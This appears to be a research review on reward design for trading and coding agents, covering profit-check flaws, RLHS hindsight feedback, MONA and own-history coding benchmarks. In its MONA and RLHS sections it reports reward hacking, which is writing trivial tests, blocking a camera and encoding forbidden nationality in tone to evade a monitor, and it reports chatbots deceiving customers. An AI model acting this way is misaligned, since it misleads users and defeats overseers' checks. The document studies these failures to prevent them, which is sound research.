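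*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models a manager who can secretly gamble to look more skilled. Both the manager and the investors learn how skilled the manager is by watching the returns. In the model, the best way to gamble is to sell disaster insurance and add some random noise so that investors can't recognise the trade. The temptation to gamble is greatest for impatient managers and for those whose good reputation would bring in a lot of new money.

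Their contract moves the payment dates according to the manager's cumulative performance. A gamble can mislead investors for a while, but its effect on their beliefs fades as the record grows and reveals the manager's true skill. The contract also keeps the promised payment at least as high as what the manager could earn by leaving, so there is no reason to renegotiate. Within the model, this removes all incentive to gamble. The contract is meant to stop a manager of unknown skill from gambling, which is a narrower goal than Foster and Young's of keeping out anyone with no skill. It also depends on a long record, which is hard to collect in training.

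### What a profit check rewards

A verifier that gives 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss resembles the contracts in Foster and Young's theorem, because its rewards depend only on returns and are never negative. If it only requires an agent to beat the benchmark by 1% over an episode, an agent with no skill can aim for *x* = 1.01 and succeed 99% of the time.

The check can even prefer a strategy that loses money on average to one that makes money. Suppose an insurance-like trade earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 otherwise. Its average result is 0.99 − 2, or −1.01. A sound trade has an average result of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. If an episode consists of 20 independent trades of one kind, the results are:

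| | Insurance-like trade | Sound trade |
|---|---|---|
| Average result of 20 trades | −20.2 | +2.0 |
| Chance of ending in profit | 82% | 67% |

One large loss wipes out the gains from the other 19 trades, so the insurance seller makes a profit only if no loss occurs, which has a probability of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The sound trader's total has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so if it follows a bell curve, it ends above zero 67% of the time. Training on this check would therefore favour the insurance seller by 15 percentage points, although that strategy earns 22.2 less per episode on average.

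Longer episodes help up to a point. With 34 or more trades per episode, the sound strategy passes more often than the insurance seller. But if the loss is ten times rarer and ten times larger, the insurance seller passes more often until episodes reach about 133 trades. An episode long enough to remove one bad strategy's advantage can therefore still favor a similar strategy with rarer losses.

### Scoring the size of losses

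The wrong strategy scores higher on the check because a loss of 1 counts the same as a loss of 181. Using the final balance as the reward corrects this on average, since the insurance seller then scores −20.2 and the sound trader 2. Foster and Young's objection to penalties is weaker here because a model in training, unlike their skilled manager, cannot leave and invest privately. The developer can therefore make penalties as large as the losses.

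However, the training algorithm can undo the correction. The group-based update described earlier subtracts the mean reward of eight attempts from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts in a group sell insurance and four trade soundly. For simplicity, assume each sound attempt earns exactly 2 and each seller has at most one large loss.

In 45% of these groups, no large loss occurs, so each seller earns 20 and gets an advantage of +1, while each sound attempt gets −1. In another 40%, exactly one seller ends at −181. This loss lowers the four sellers' average reward but also inflates the standard deviation, so their average advantage is only about −0.25. Over all possible groups, selling insurance has an average advantage of about +0.26, so training would still make it more likely, even though the reward now includes the full loss.

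Without the division by the standard deviation, the insurance seller's average advantage would be about −9.3, and training would move in the right direction. But training would also be unstable, because a few groups with large losses would produce much larger updates than the rest.

A test's result also depends on how the tester summarises risk. Banks commonly use *Value at Risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, often 5% of the time. For a single insurance-like trade that loses money 1% of the time, the 5% Value at Risk is a gain of 1. Over 20 such trades, it is a loss of 181. It is harder to hide the average loss or the worst plausible loss by making the disaster rarer, but a tester can estimate these losses from results only if some results include a disaster.

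### How many episodes it takes to see a loss

If each trade has a probability *p* of a large loss, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trades is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.01, the chance of seeing no loss is 37% after 100 trades and 5% after 300. A tester needs about 3/*p* trades for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss, or roughly 3,000 if the loss comes once in a thousand trades. Training runs can include that many trades, but a final test of a finished agent often can't. In a single episode of 20 trades, the insurance seller will most likely gain 20 and look ten times as good as the sound trader does on average.

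Seeing one loss still doesn't reveal how common such losses are. Lo considers an event with a true probability of 5% a year. To estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point, an investor would need

0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475

years of data. A tester can reduce the requirement by assuming that returns follow a bell curve, but Lo warns that hedge-fund returns contain many more extreme events than a bell curve predicts.

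The formula also assumes that the trades are independent. A thousand episodes drawn from the same calm year all leave out the same crash, so they provide little more evidence about crashes than one episode would. Lo models how separate investments can fail together. In his model, two funds share only their exposure to a crisis, which has a probability of 0.001 in each period. The variance of the crisis's effect is ten times that of either fund's ordinary fluctuations. The correlation between the funds is below 0.01 when measured over all periods, so they look unrelated, but it rises to about 0.91 during a crisis. Episodes drawn from different markets may therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent episodes.

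### Stress scenarios and inspection

A tester who can't wait for a crash can put one into the episode. In the example above, if the sound trader's results stay the same, about 18% of episodes would need a forced large loss before the sound strategy scored higher on a profit-or-loss check. Such losses would be far less frequent in a small sample of individual trades, but the tester can choose how often to force them. Forced crashes are especially useful when the score includes the size of the loss, because even one can then show how much the agent stands to lose.

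The tester also has to choose the event that would cause the loss. Oz sold options that pay the buyer when the index rises sharply, so his investors lose their money in an unusually good year for stocks. Most people would test a fund by replaying a market crash, which his fund would pass. An agent trained against a fixed set of scenarios may similarly end up selling insurance against events outside the set, because those trades keep earning rewards.

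Anyone who inspected Oz's holdings would see the risk immediately, because his contracts state that he owes $111 million if the index passes a certain level. Lo's second imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, is harder to inspect because it holds no options. It buys and sells ordinary stocks in a pattern that produces nearly the same gains and losses as a sold put option. In one stock it starts with 7,057 shares at a price of $40, holds 33,013 when the price falls to $36.50, and sells most of them as the price recovers. An investor reading the weekly reports would see what looks like a sensible habit of buying when prices are low. The danger comes from the fund's rule for what to buy next, which a list of current holdings doesn't include.

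Developers have an advantage over Lo's investors because they can run the agent on price histories they invent, although they can't read its trading rule directly from its weights. Starting from the same holdings each time, they could let the price fall by 10%, 30% and 50% and record how many shares the agent buys. A hedge-fund manager probably wouldn't agree to this, and might behave differently if they did. Foster and Young's result doesn't rule out this test, because it concerns judgements based only on returns. The developers still have to think of the price movements that matter, and a language model may respond differently when prices look artificial.

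### Losses after the account closes

A large loss can also be impossible to observe, rather than just rare, because every episode ends before the loss is due. Suppose an agent sells an option that expires in 30 days, and the verifier checks the account after 20. If the verifier counts only cash, the premium appears as profit in every episode. Running more episodes wouldn't reveal the loss, because each one ends ten days before the option expires.

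The remedy is to count what the agent still owes. On the day Oz sells his calls, his cash rises from $100 million to about $111 million, so a check on cash alone would record an 11% profit. But he has also taken on obligations with a market value of about $11 million, and subtracting them brings the profit back to zero. This market value serves the same purpose as a learned estimate of future reward for the simulated robot at its time limit, but a finished code repository has no comparable price.

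Valuing open positions doesn't solve the problem of losses that rarely occur within the episode. If the options expire on day 15 and the account closes on day 20, no liability remains to subtract, and the premium is a real profit for that episode. The tester then needs more episodes, stress scenarios or a closer look at the strategy. Markets can also misprice rare events, and assets that seldom trade may have no market price. A valuation covers only the positions the agent has already taken, so if the agent keeps trading after the test, the valuation excludes the risk of its next option sale.

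## Training experiments that change when or how outcomes are judged

A developer who wants the reward to include the value after *T* can wait for the outcome, simulate it, ask someone to predict it, or estimate it from past cases. Waiting is rarely practical during training. Researchers have tried the other three, mostly in small experiments, and disagree about whether an evaluator should see outcomes.

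### Shopping advice rated before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers of an online shop. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), collects a rating when the conversation ends, before the customer has used the product. Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) instead uses *hindsight feedback*, a judgement the evaluator gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome.

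In each scenario the shop offers three products of one type, such as televisions. Each has a price and eight features. The chatbot sees the full table of features, but the customer has to ask about them. Some features are unspecified, so an honest chatbot sometimes has to say it doesn't know. The customer has one absolute requirement and either buys a product or leaves.

The team built similar tasks for recommending restaurants and online courses. For each task they collected 11,000 comparisons, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation, and wrote another 1,200 scenarios for testing. In each comparison, a simulated customer consulted two chatbots and chose the one that gave better service. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, simulated the customers and what happened after they made their choice. The chatbots were the much smaller Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

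Liang and colleagues measured the result by *true utility*, *U*:

- *U* = 0 if the customer buys nothing
- *U* = −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- *U* = (price of the cheapest suitable product) / (price paid) otherwise

In one scenario, the customer needed a television that could play 3D films. Televisions A ($1,807) and B ($1,475) could, but the table didn't specify whether C ($953) could. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that all three could, and the customer chose C. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that C's 3D capability was unspecified, and the customer bought B, for a utility of 1. Buying A would have given a utility of 1,475/1,807, or 0.82.

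The main experiments used *partial hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns only some of what followed, such as whether the purchased product met the requirement. *Oracle hindsight* reveals everything. For Llama 2 7B in the shopping task, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1, the results were:

| Training method | Evaluator's judgement | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | At the end of the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
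| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | At the end of the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

DPO learns directly from the fixed set of comparisons. PPO first trains a model to predict the evaluator's preferences, then has the chatbot write new replies and rewards it according to that model.

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought something unsuitable. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. Partial hindsight made the chatbot useful, but a utility of 0.18 is still far below what good advice would achieve. Oracle hindsight brought satisfaction and utility closer together. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction while lowering utility, and hindsight raised utility.

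Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with partial hindsight |
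|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference and would have slightly preferred the chatbot that most people later regretted using.

This is good evidence that the timing of a judgement can change what a model learns, because the two versions differed in little else. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and the outcome came within a study that typically took five minutes. The chatbot also misled its evaluators with false claims, whereas an agent that writes fragile code may pass its tests without deceiving anyone. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of a later judgement than of how often agents do work that fails later.

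### Why flattery stops paying

At the end of a conversation, customers can only judge the advice by what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has just influenced those expectations. The two kinds of feedback average utility over different things:

immediate rating ≈ average *U* according to what the customer now believes

hindsight rating ≈ average *U* over the outcomes that the simulator produces

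Suppose television C has a 10% chance of being able to play 3D films, and would be the cheapest suitable one if it could. Buying it has an average utility of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8. If the chatbot claims that C definitely plays 3D films, the customer expects a utility of 1 and gives a high rating. The claim doesn't change the television, so a simulator that ignores the conversation still produces an average utility of −0.8. The lie now lowers the chatbot's reward because it leads the customer to a bad purchase.

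Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate simulator, provided its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says. They tested this by having Llama 2 7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

Flattery can't change what the simulator predicts for a given purchase, but the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys. It can therefore learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator wrongly treats every $1,000 television as suitable, training will reward the chatbot for recommending those televisions.

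Partial hindsight can also miss a chatbot's omissions. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models A ($950) and B ($770) both had them, but the chatbot said that only A did. The customer bought A and would have found that the racks were adjustable, as promised. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81. The simulated outcome extended past the purchase, but not to the customer later discovering that the cheaper model would also have met the need.

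Liang and colleagues also calculate how much a limited view of the future can distort a comparison. If the evaluator sees *N* steps of the outcome, the steps left out can change the difference in value between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 99 when *N* = 0, about 36 after 100 steps, and below 1 after about 460. The limit grows with the worst possible loss, so it gives little reassurance about a trading strategy that could lose 200 times its usual profit.

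### Approving a step before its outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take almost the opposite approach. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It keeps outcomes away from the evaluator and asks for a prediction instead. For each step that an agent takes, the two training methods count:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected reward for all later steps

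MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer. In the earlier decomposition, MONA moves *T* to the end of each step and replaces everything after it with a human or automated prediction.

The purpose is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which one action sets up an undeserved reward for a later one. Most of this hacking is tampering, but one of the experiments resembles honestly passing a weak check. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote ten test cases for a small programming task, then wrote code that earned reward for passing them. Another language model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the task the tests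 covered.

To see how the incentives differ, suppose simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9 in the first step, and the agent's code then passes 95% of the tests if they are simple and 60% if they are thorough.

| | Simple tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward over both steps (ordinary training) | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| Reward that the first step receives under MONA | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Ordinary training favours simple tests because they make the second step easier. MONA favours neither simple nor thorough tests, so the agent keeps writing tests as it did before. An overseer who wanted more thorough tests would have to include coverage in the approval.

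Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led the model to write valid but very simple tests, and code that scored well on those tests but badly on separate, high-quality ones. Training with MONA led to lower training scores but better code. They ran both methods with ten random seeds. They had instructed the model to behave as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, so the result is harder to apply to an agent that already codes well.

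The second experiment used loan applications. The agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Ordinary training taught the agent to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio and an English applicant with identical finances as having very little disposable income. The later decision depended on this difference, but the monitor did not penalise it. Agents trained with MONA scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality, and changing the nationality had little effect on their decisions.

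The third was a small grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push two boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data that the original team released for a neural-network version. Ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA led to no tampering and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the training runs, so these figures are not an independent replication.

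### Good plans that an overseer would reject

An agent trained with MONA misses out on plans that would work but that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who rated the move before seeing the rest of the game would probably have rejected it. A coding agent might similarly lose reward for an unfamiliar design that would have made later changes easier.

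A compromise is to count actual rewards for the next few steps and use approval for what follows. In the camera experiment, counting actual rewards over more steps allowed good performance when the approval was noisy, but made tampering more likely. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems because they think better monitoring is enough.

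MONA also can't prevent a bad action that earns its reward in a single step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Code that leaves database connections open could earn approval too, if the overseer didn't notice the problem.

The experiments used perfect or fairly simple overseers, and Heath tested overseers that had to learn. He trained simple classifiers to distinguish intended behaviour from tampering and used their predictions as approval. The best run had no tampering, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has few opportunities to tamper, so the result doesn't show whether a learned overseer would be safe.

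### When seeing the outcome helps

*MONA* also directly tests outcome-based approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model decide based on the agent's summary, and they used the result as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to use nationality in its decision. They cite this as a weakness of hindsight feedback and name *RLHS* specifically. They argue for basing approval on foresight and using other methods for single-step problems such as flattery.

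The two sets of results are compatible. In the shopping task, the outcome measured what the customer wanted, so it corrected a false impression. In the loan task, the recorded outcome rewarded decisions based on nationality, which the overseer had forbidden. Showing the evaluator more of that outcome brought back the unwanted incentive.

Hindsight therefore helps when the later measurement is better than the early judgement, which isn't guaranteed. A year without reported faults might mean that the code was sound, or that nobody noticed its failures. Rewarding the absence of reports could bring back Christiano's problem of systems that learn to satisfy their monitors.

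### Predicting late outcomes from early measures

A developer with good records may not need a simulator or an overseer. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for researchers who can't wait for a long-term result. The method uses two datasets. The first comes from an experiment that shows how a programme changes early measures, such as school test scores, but ends before anyone can see the programme's effect on graduation. The second records early measures and graduation for other students, but not who took part in the programme.

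The *surrogate index* is the average late outcome among people in the second dataset who had the same early measures and background. The estimated effect of the programme is the difference it makes to the average index. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra point in maths predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading predicts 1 percentage point, the estimated effect on graduation is

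4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points

This estimate relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** within the experiment, people with and without the programme are comparable once their backgrounds are taken into account. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same early measures and background, knowing who received the programme reveals nothing more about the late outcome.
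- **Comparability:** the early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in both datasets.

Surrogacy is usually the hardest assumption to defend. Smaller classes may improve skills that affect later earnings but that tests don't measure, so test scores would miss part of the benefit. Researchers can't test the assumption with only these two datasets, because neither contains both the programme and the late outcome.

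Athey and colleagues checked the method on a Californian job-training programme that researchers had followed for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and predicted them from early employment, earnings and welfare records, using data from three other places. Six quarters of early data gave estimates close to the actual long-term effects. For average employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the long-term data. They suggest building a library of indices that have passed this kind of check, since an index that works in one setting may not work in another.

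Companies use similar predictions to shorten product tests. *Evaluating for the long term* describes the simplest version, which multiplies the short-term effect on a measure by a conversion factor to estimate the long-term effect on the same measure.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines the short term as seven days or the length of a typical experiment.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested this version on 200 experiments at Netflix. Predictions from 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as the effects measured at 63 days about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial in the 63-day results.

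*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) uses an index of early measures to decide which customers should receive which treatment. The researchers later checked these choices against 18 months of revenue. Choosing by the index worked better than choosing by raw revenue from the first one to six months, and the revenue-based choices didn't detectably improve on the company's existing practice. How a developer combines early measures can therefore matter a great deal.

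### How training can break the prediction

These studies used an index to choose among options that people had designed. Training an agent on an index is riskier, because the agent can produce work unlike anything in the records.

Suppose that in past software projects, skilled developers left 5 overlong functions per project and later changes took 10 hours, while less skilled developers left 25 and later changes took 50. An index based on these records predicts 2 hours of later work for each overlong function. An agent that splits 20 such functions into shorter pieces would earn credit for saving 40 hours. But if the skilled developers' projects were easier to change because of their overall design, splitting the functions may save no time.

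The developers' skill affected both the early measure and the late outcome, so the index attributed the effects of good design to function length. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a hidden common cause can make an index overstate long-term benefits. It can also produce a *surrogate paradox*, where a change increases short-term engagement but reduces the number of customers who stay.

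*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that many traditional measures of maintainability didn't explain why later agents had more trouble building on agent-written code. A developer would need to find measures that do predict this trouble, then keep checking them against real later work as training changes the agent's code.

### What each method must know about the future

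RLHS needs a simulator that can work out what follows from a decision. MONA needs an overseer who can judge where a step will lead. A surrogate index needs records of similar work that include both early measures and late outcomes. The earlier examples show how different these requirements are:

| | Unclosed database connections | Tax rate copied into nine files | Insurance-like trades |
|---|---|---|---|
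| RLHS | The simulation must include heavy traffic | The simulation must include a second currency | Most simulated outcomes show a profit |
| MONA | The overseer must notice the open connections | The overseer must expect the tax rules to change | The overseer must understand what the agent owes |
| Surrogate index | An early measure must reflect the open connections | Past projects must show the cost of duplication | Past returns alone can't reveal the risk |

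Judging in hindsight works least well for the trades, because an evaluator who sees one simulated outcome will usually see a profit and approve. Like an investor with a clawback, the evaluator can penalise a loss only after it occurs. An overseer who reads the contracts could object earlier.

The shopping experiment avoided most of these difficulties because the outcome was already fixed when the conversation ended. The simulator only had to reveal, for example, whether a television could play 3D films. By contrast, the features a shop's owner will request in three years are not yet determined. MONA's language-model experiments were also short, with only two steps per episode.

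### Rewarding code for what happens in later tasks

For coding agents, a more direct approach would be to give another agent a later task that starts from the submitted code and include the result in the reward:

*R* = score on the first task + *w* × score on the later task

where *w* is the weight that the developer gives to later work. Two patches that pass the same tests could then receive different rewards if one makes the next change easier.

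A brief search found no published experiment that trained a coding agent this way. Mehta and colleagues, for example, still calculate their whole reward when the first task ends. *The Verification Horizon* suggests learning continuously from users' feedback, but as future work. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) also only proposes using later tasks to decide whether an agent should keep changes to its own memory and tools.

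The closest practical result doesn't involve training. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) sent agents a short message whenever they changed a function whose complexity exceeded a limit. Across three benchmarks and four models, the messages reduced the concentration of complexity in the code without affecting its correctness on hidden tests. This shows that agents can respond to a measure of code quality while they work, but not whether the simpler code saves effort later.

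The computation needed to train on later tasks is an obstacle, but it may be smaller than it seems. Suppose durable code raises the success rate on a later task from 60% to 70%. Measuring the success rate for one patch to within a standard error of 5 percentage points would take about 90 attempts at the later task, and doing this for every patch would multiply the number of agent runs by about 90. But training doesn't need a precise measurement of every patch. With 13,600 patches, half of them durable, and one later attempt for each, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 0.8 percentage points, and the number of agent runs would only roughly double.

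The developer would still have to choose the later tasks and the agent that attempts them. If those tasks always involve new currencies, the first agent may learn to prepare only for new currencies. It may also learn to write code that suits one successor, much as the agent in the loan experiment learned to influence a frozen decision-maker. Varying both the tasks and the successor would reduce the reward for this specialization. Testing with tasks and successors not used in training would show whether the agent had learned to write code that is easier to change in general.

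## Controlled tests of code under later changes

Training agents on later tasks is still only a proposal, but researchers have begun to test agents on them. In these own-history evaluations, an agent starts each task from the code it left in the previous one, so it has to work with the results of any shortcut it took. Most coding benchmarks instead restore the human developers' code before every task, which removes the effects of the agent's earlier changes.

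### A program that keeps growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each a series of three to eight requests called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent writes the first version from scratch and then extends its own code at each later checkpoint. Every checkpoint starts in a new session, so the agent has its old files but no memory of why it wrote them that way. The requests describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests, so it has to choose the internal structure itself.

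One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or a text pattern.
2. Also search JavaScript and C++ files.
3. Search by the structure of the code, with placeholders for the parts that can vary.
4. Add rules for selecting parts of the code and fixing matches automatically.
5. Also search Go, Rust and Java files.

An agent can pass the first checkpoint with logic that only works for Python. This causes no trouble until the second checkpoint, which adds two languages. The fifth adds three more. An agent that handled languages through a common interface would have much less to rewrite. The problem resembles the tax rate copied into nine files, except that here the testers wrote the later requests in advance.

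Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and counted passes in three ways:

| Measure | Tests that must pass | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | All tests, including those from earlier checkpoints | 14.8% (GPT 5.5) |
| Isolated | All tests of the current checkpoint | 28.1% (GPT 5.5) |
| Core | Only tests of behaviour that the request states or shows | 67.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. The strict measure is harsh because one unrepaired mistake at the second checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail too. In almost half of the checkpoints where GPT 5.5 got all the new behaviour right, something from an earlier checkpoint was broken. GPT 5.5 was the newest model in the comparison, so later models may do better.

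### Measuring erosion and verbosity

The benchmark also measures the structure of the code. *Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every condition and loop. Orlanski and colleagues combine it with length to give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

*Structural erosion* is the share of this mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

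erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 9-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 3 × √9 = 9, for a total of 90. Erosion is 200/290, or about 0.69.

*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once. A line that does both is counted once.

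In the code-search problem, one solution ended up with a 117-line function that had a branch for every type of rule. In another problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which repeated the same two branches for each of seven options.

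Erosion increased in 77% of trajectories (each one agent's run through one problem), and verbosity increased in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that rise is expected because larger programs have more functions of every kind, but erosion is a share, so it doesn't increase just because the program gets bigger.

### Comparison with human projects

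Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Human repositories | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |
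| Share in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |

Human code tends to become more verbose over time, but the agents' code was much more verbose and eroded, and it got worse faster. The gap doesn't come from comparing agents with only the best human work, because average erosion was similar in hobby projects (0.33) and the most popular projects (0.37).

The difference in speed is hard to interpret because an agent's step adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a human step runs from one sampled commit to the next. The human steps are often in mature projects, where a few hundred new lines barely change the average. A fairer comparison would have human developers build the same 36 programs from the same requests.

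A high verbosity score can also come from a deliberate design choice rather than carelessness. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This duplicates a lot of code, but it lets developers change one model without affecting the others.

### Cleaner code that passed no more tests

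Orlanski and colleagues then tried telling agents to write better code. One prompt warned against oversized functions, deep nesting, unnecessary checks and similar habits. Averaged over all checkpoints, the results were:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
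| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

The code was cleaner from the start, but for all three models except GPT 5.4, it still deteriorated as the program grew. Another prompt, which asked agents to plan before coding, improved structure less. On average, the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12%.

GPT 5.5 passed fewer checkpoints, 18 instead of 29, when the prompt cut its erosion by more than half. This is only weak evidence against the idea that erosion makes later work much harder, because the table gives one run for each prompt and the extra instructions may have distracted the agent from correctness.

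The correlations support the same conclusion, though. The amount of code predicted later trouble better than how the code was organised. On a scale from −1 to 1, erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate at the next checkpoint, practically zero, and 0.167 with the next checkpoint's cost. For the number of lines in the program, the correlations were −0.212 and 0.502.

These correlations don't establish that messy code leads to later failure, but they don't rule it out either. The difficulty of the next request also affects whether an agent passes, and most of the agents' code was fairly eroded, leaving few clean programs for comparison. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* found that automatic messages can lead agents to write less complex code, but SlopCodeBench gives little reason to expect that this alone would help them pass later tasks.

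Even the best agent in this experiment passed all the tests at only 14.8% of checkpoints, so the averages mainly describe programs that a thorough check would have rejected. To find out whether passing code causes later failures, an experiment would need to compare how an agent handles the same request from different starting code.

### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the code that human developers wrote for the earlier tasks and once from its own. The instructions, model, limits and hidden tests are the same both times, so differences in the results can only come from the starting code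 or chance.

A sequence without this pairing can't show whether a decline comes from the agents' own code or from harder requests later on. In SlopCodeBench, the share of checkpoints with passing core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and either could explain the drop.

Pan and colleagues also made sure that the sequences could be completed. They replayed the developers' changes in order and kept a sequence only if each change passed its own tests and all the earlier ones, apart from a few tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose. So if an earlier test fails after an agent's work, the fault is in the agent's code.

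They tested five agent systems, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of results for the later tasks.

| | From developers' code | From the agent's own code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task passes its tests | 45.6% | 40.0% | −5.6 points |
| New and earlier tests all pass | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 points |

Both rates were lower when the agent started from its own code, in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the losses. On new tasks alone, the loss grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third. The best combination passed every test on all three tasks in only 24% of sequences.

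Taken alone, these figures seem to confirm that agents store up trouble for later. But the agents hadn't always passed the earlier tasks.

### Where the losses came from

In 1,349 of the 1,996 pairs, the agent's own code was already failing tests from an earlier task when the new one began. Pan and colleagues separated these pairs from the rest:

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Difference on the new task | Difference on all tests |
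|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

When results are weighted by the number of pairs, code that already failed tests accounts for about 5.1 of the 5.6 points lost on new tasks and the full 14.0 points lost on all tests.

The researchers then removed 10 pairs in which the agent's earlier work had already solved the new task, and 18 that they couldn't check because of errors in the test environment. In the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better on all tests when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers'. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so the data are also compatible with a slight disadvantage.

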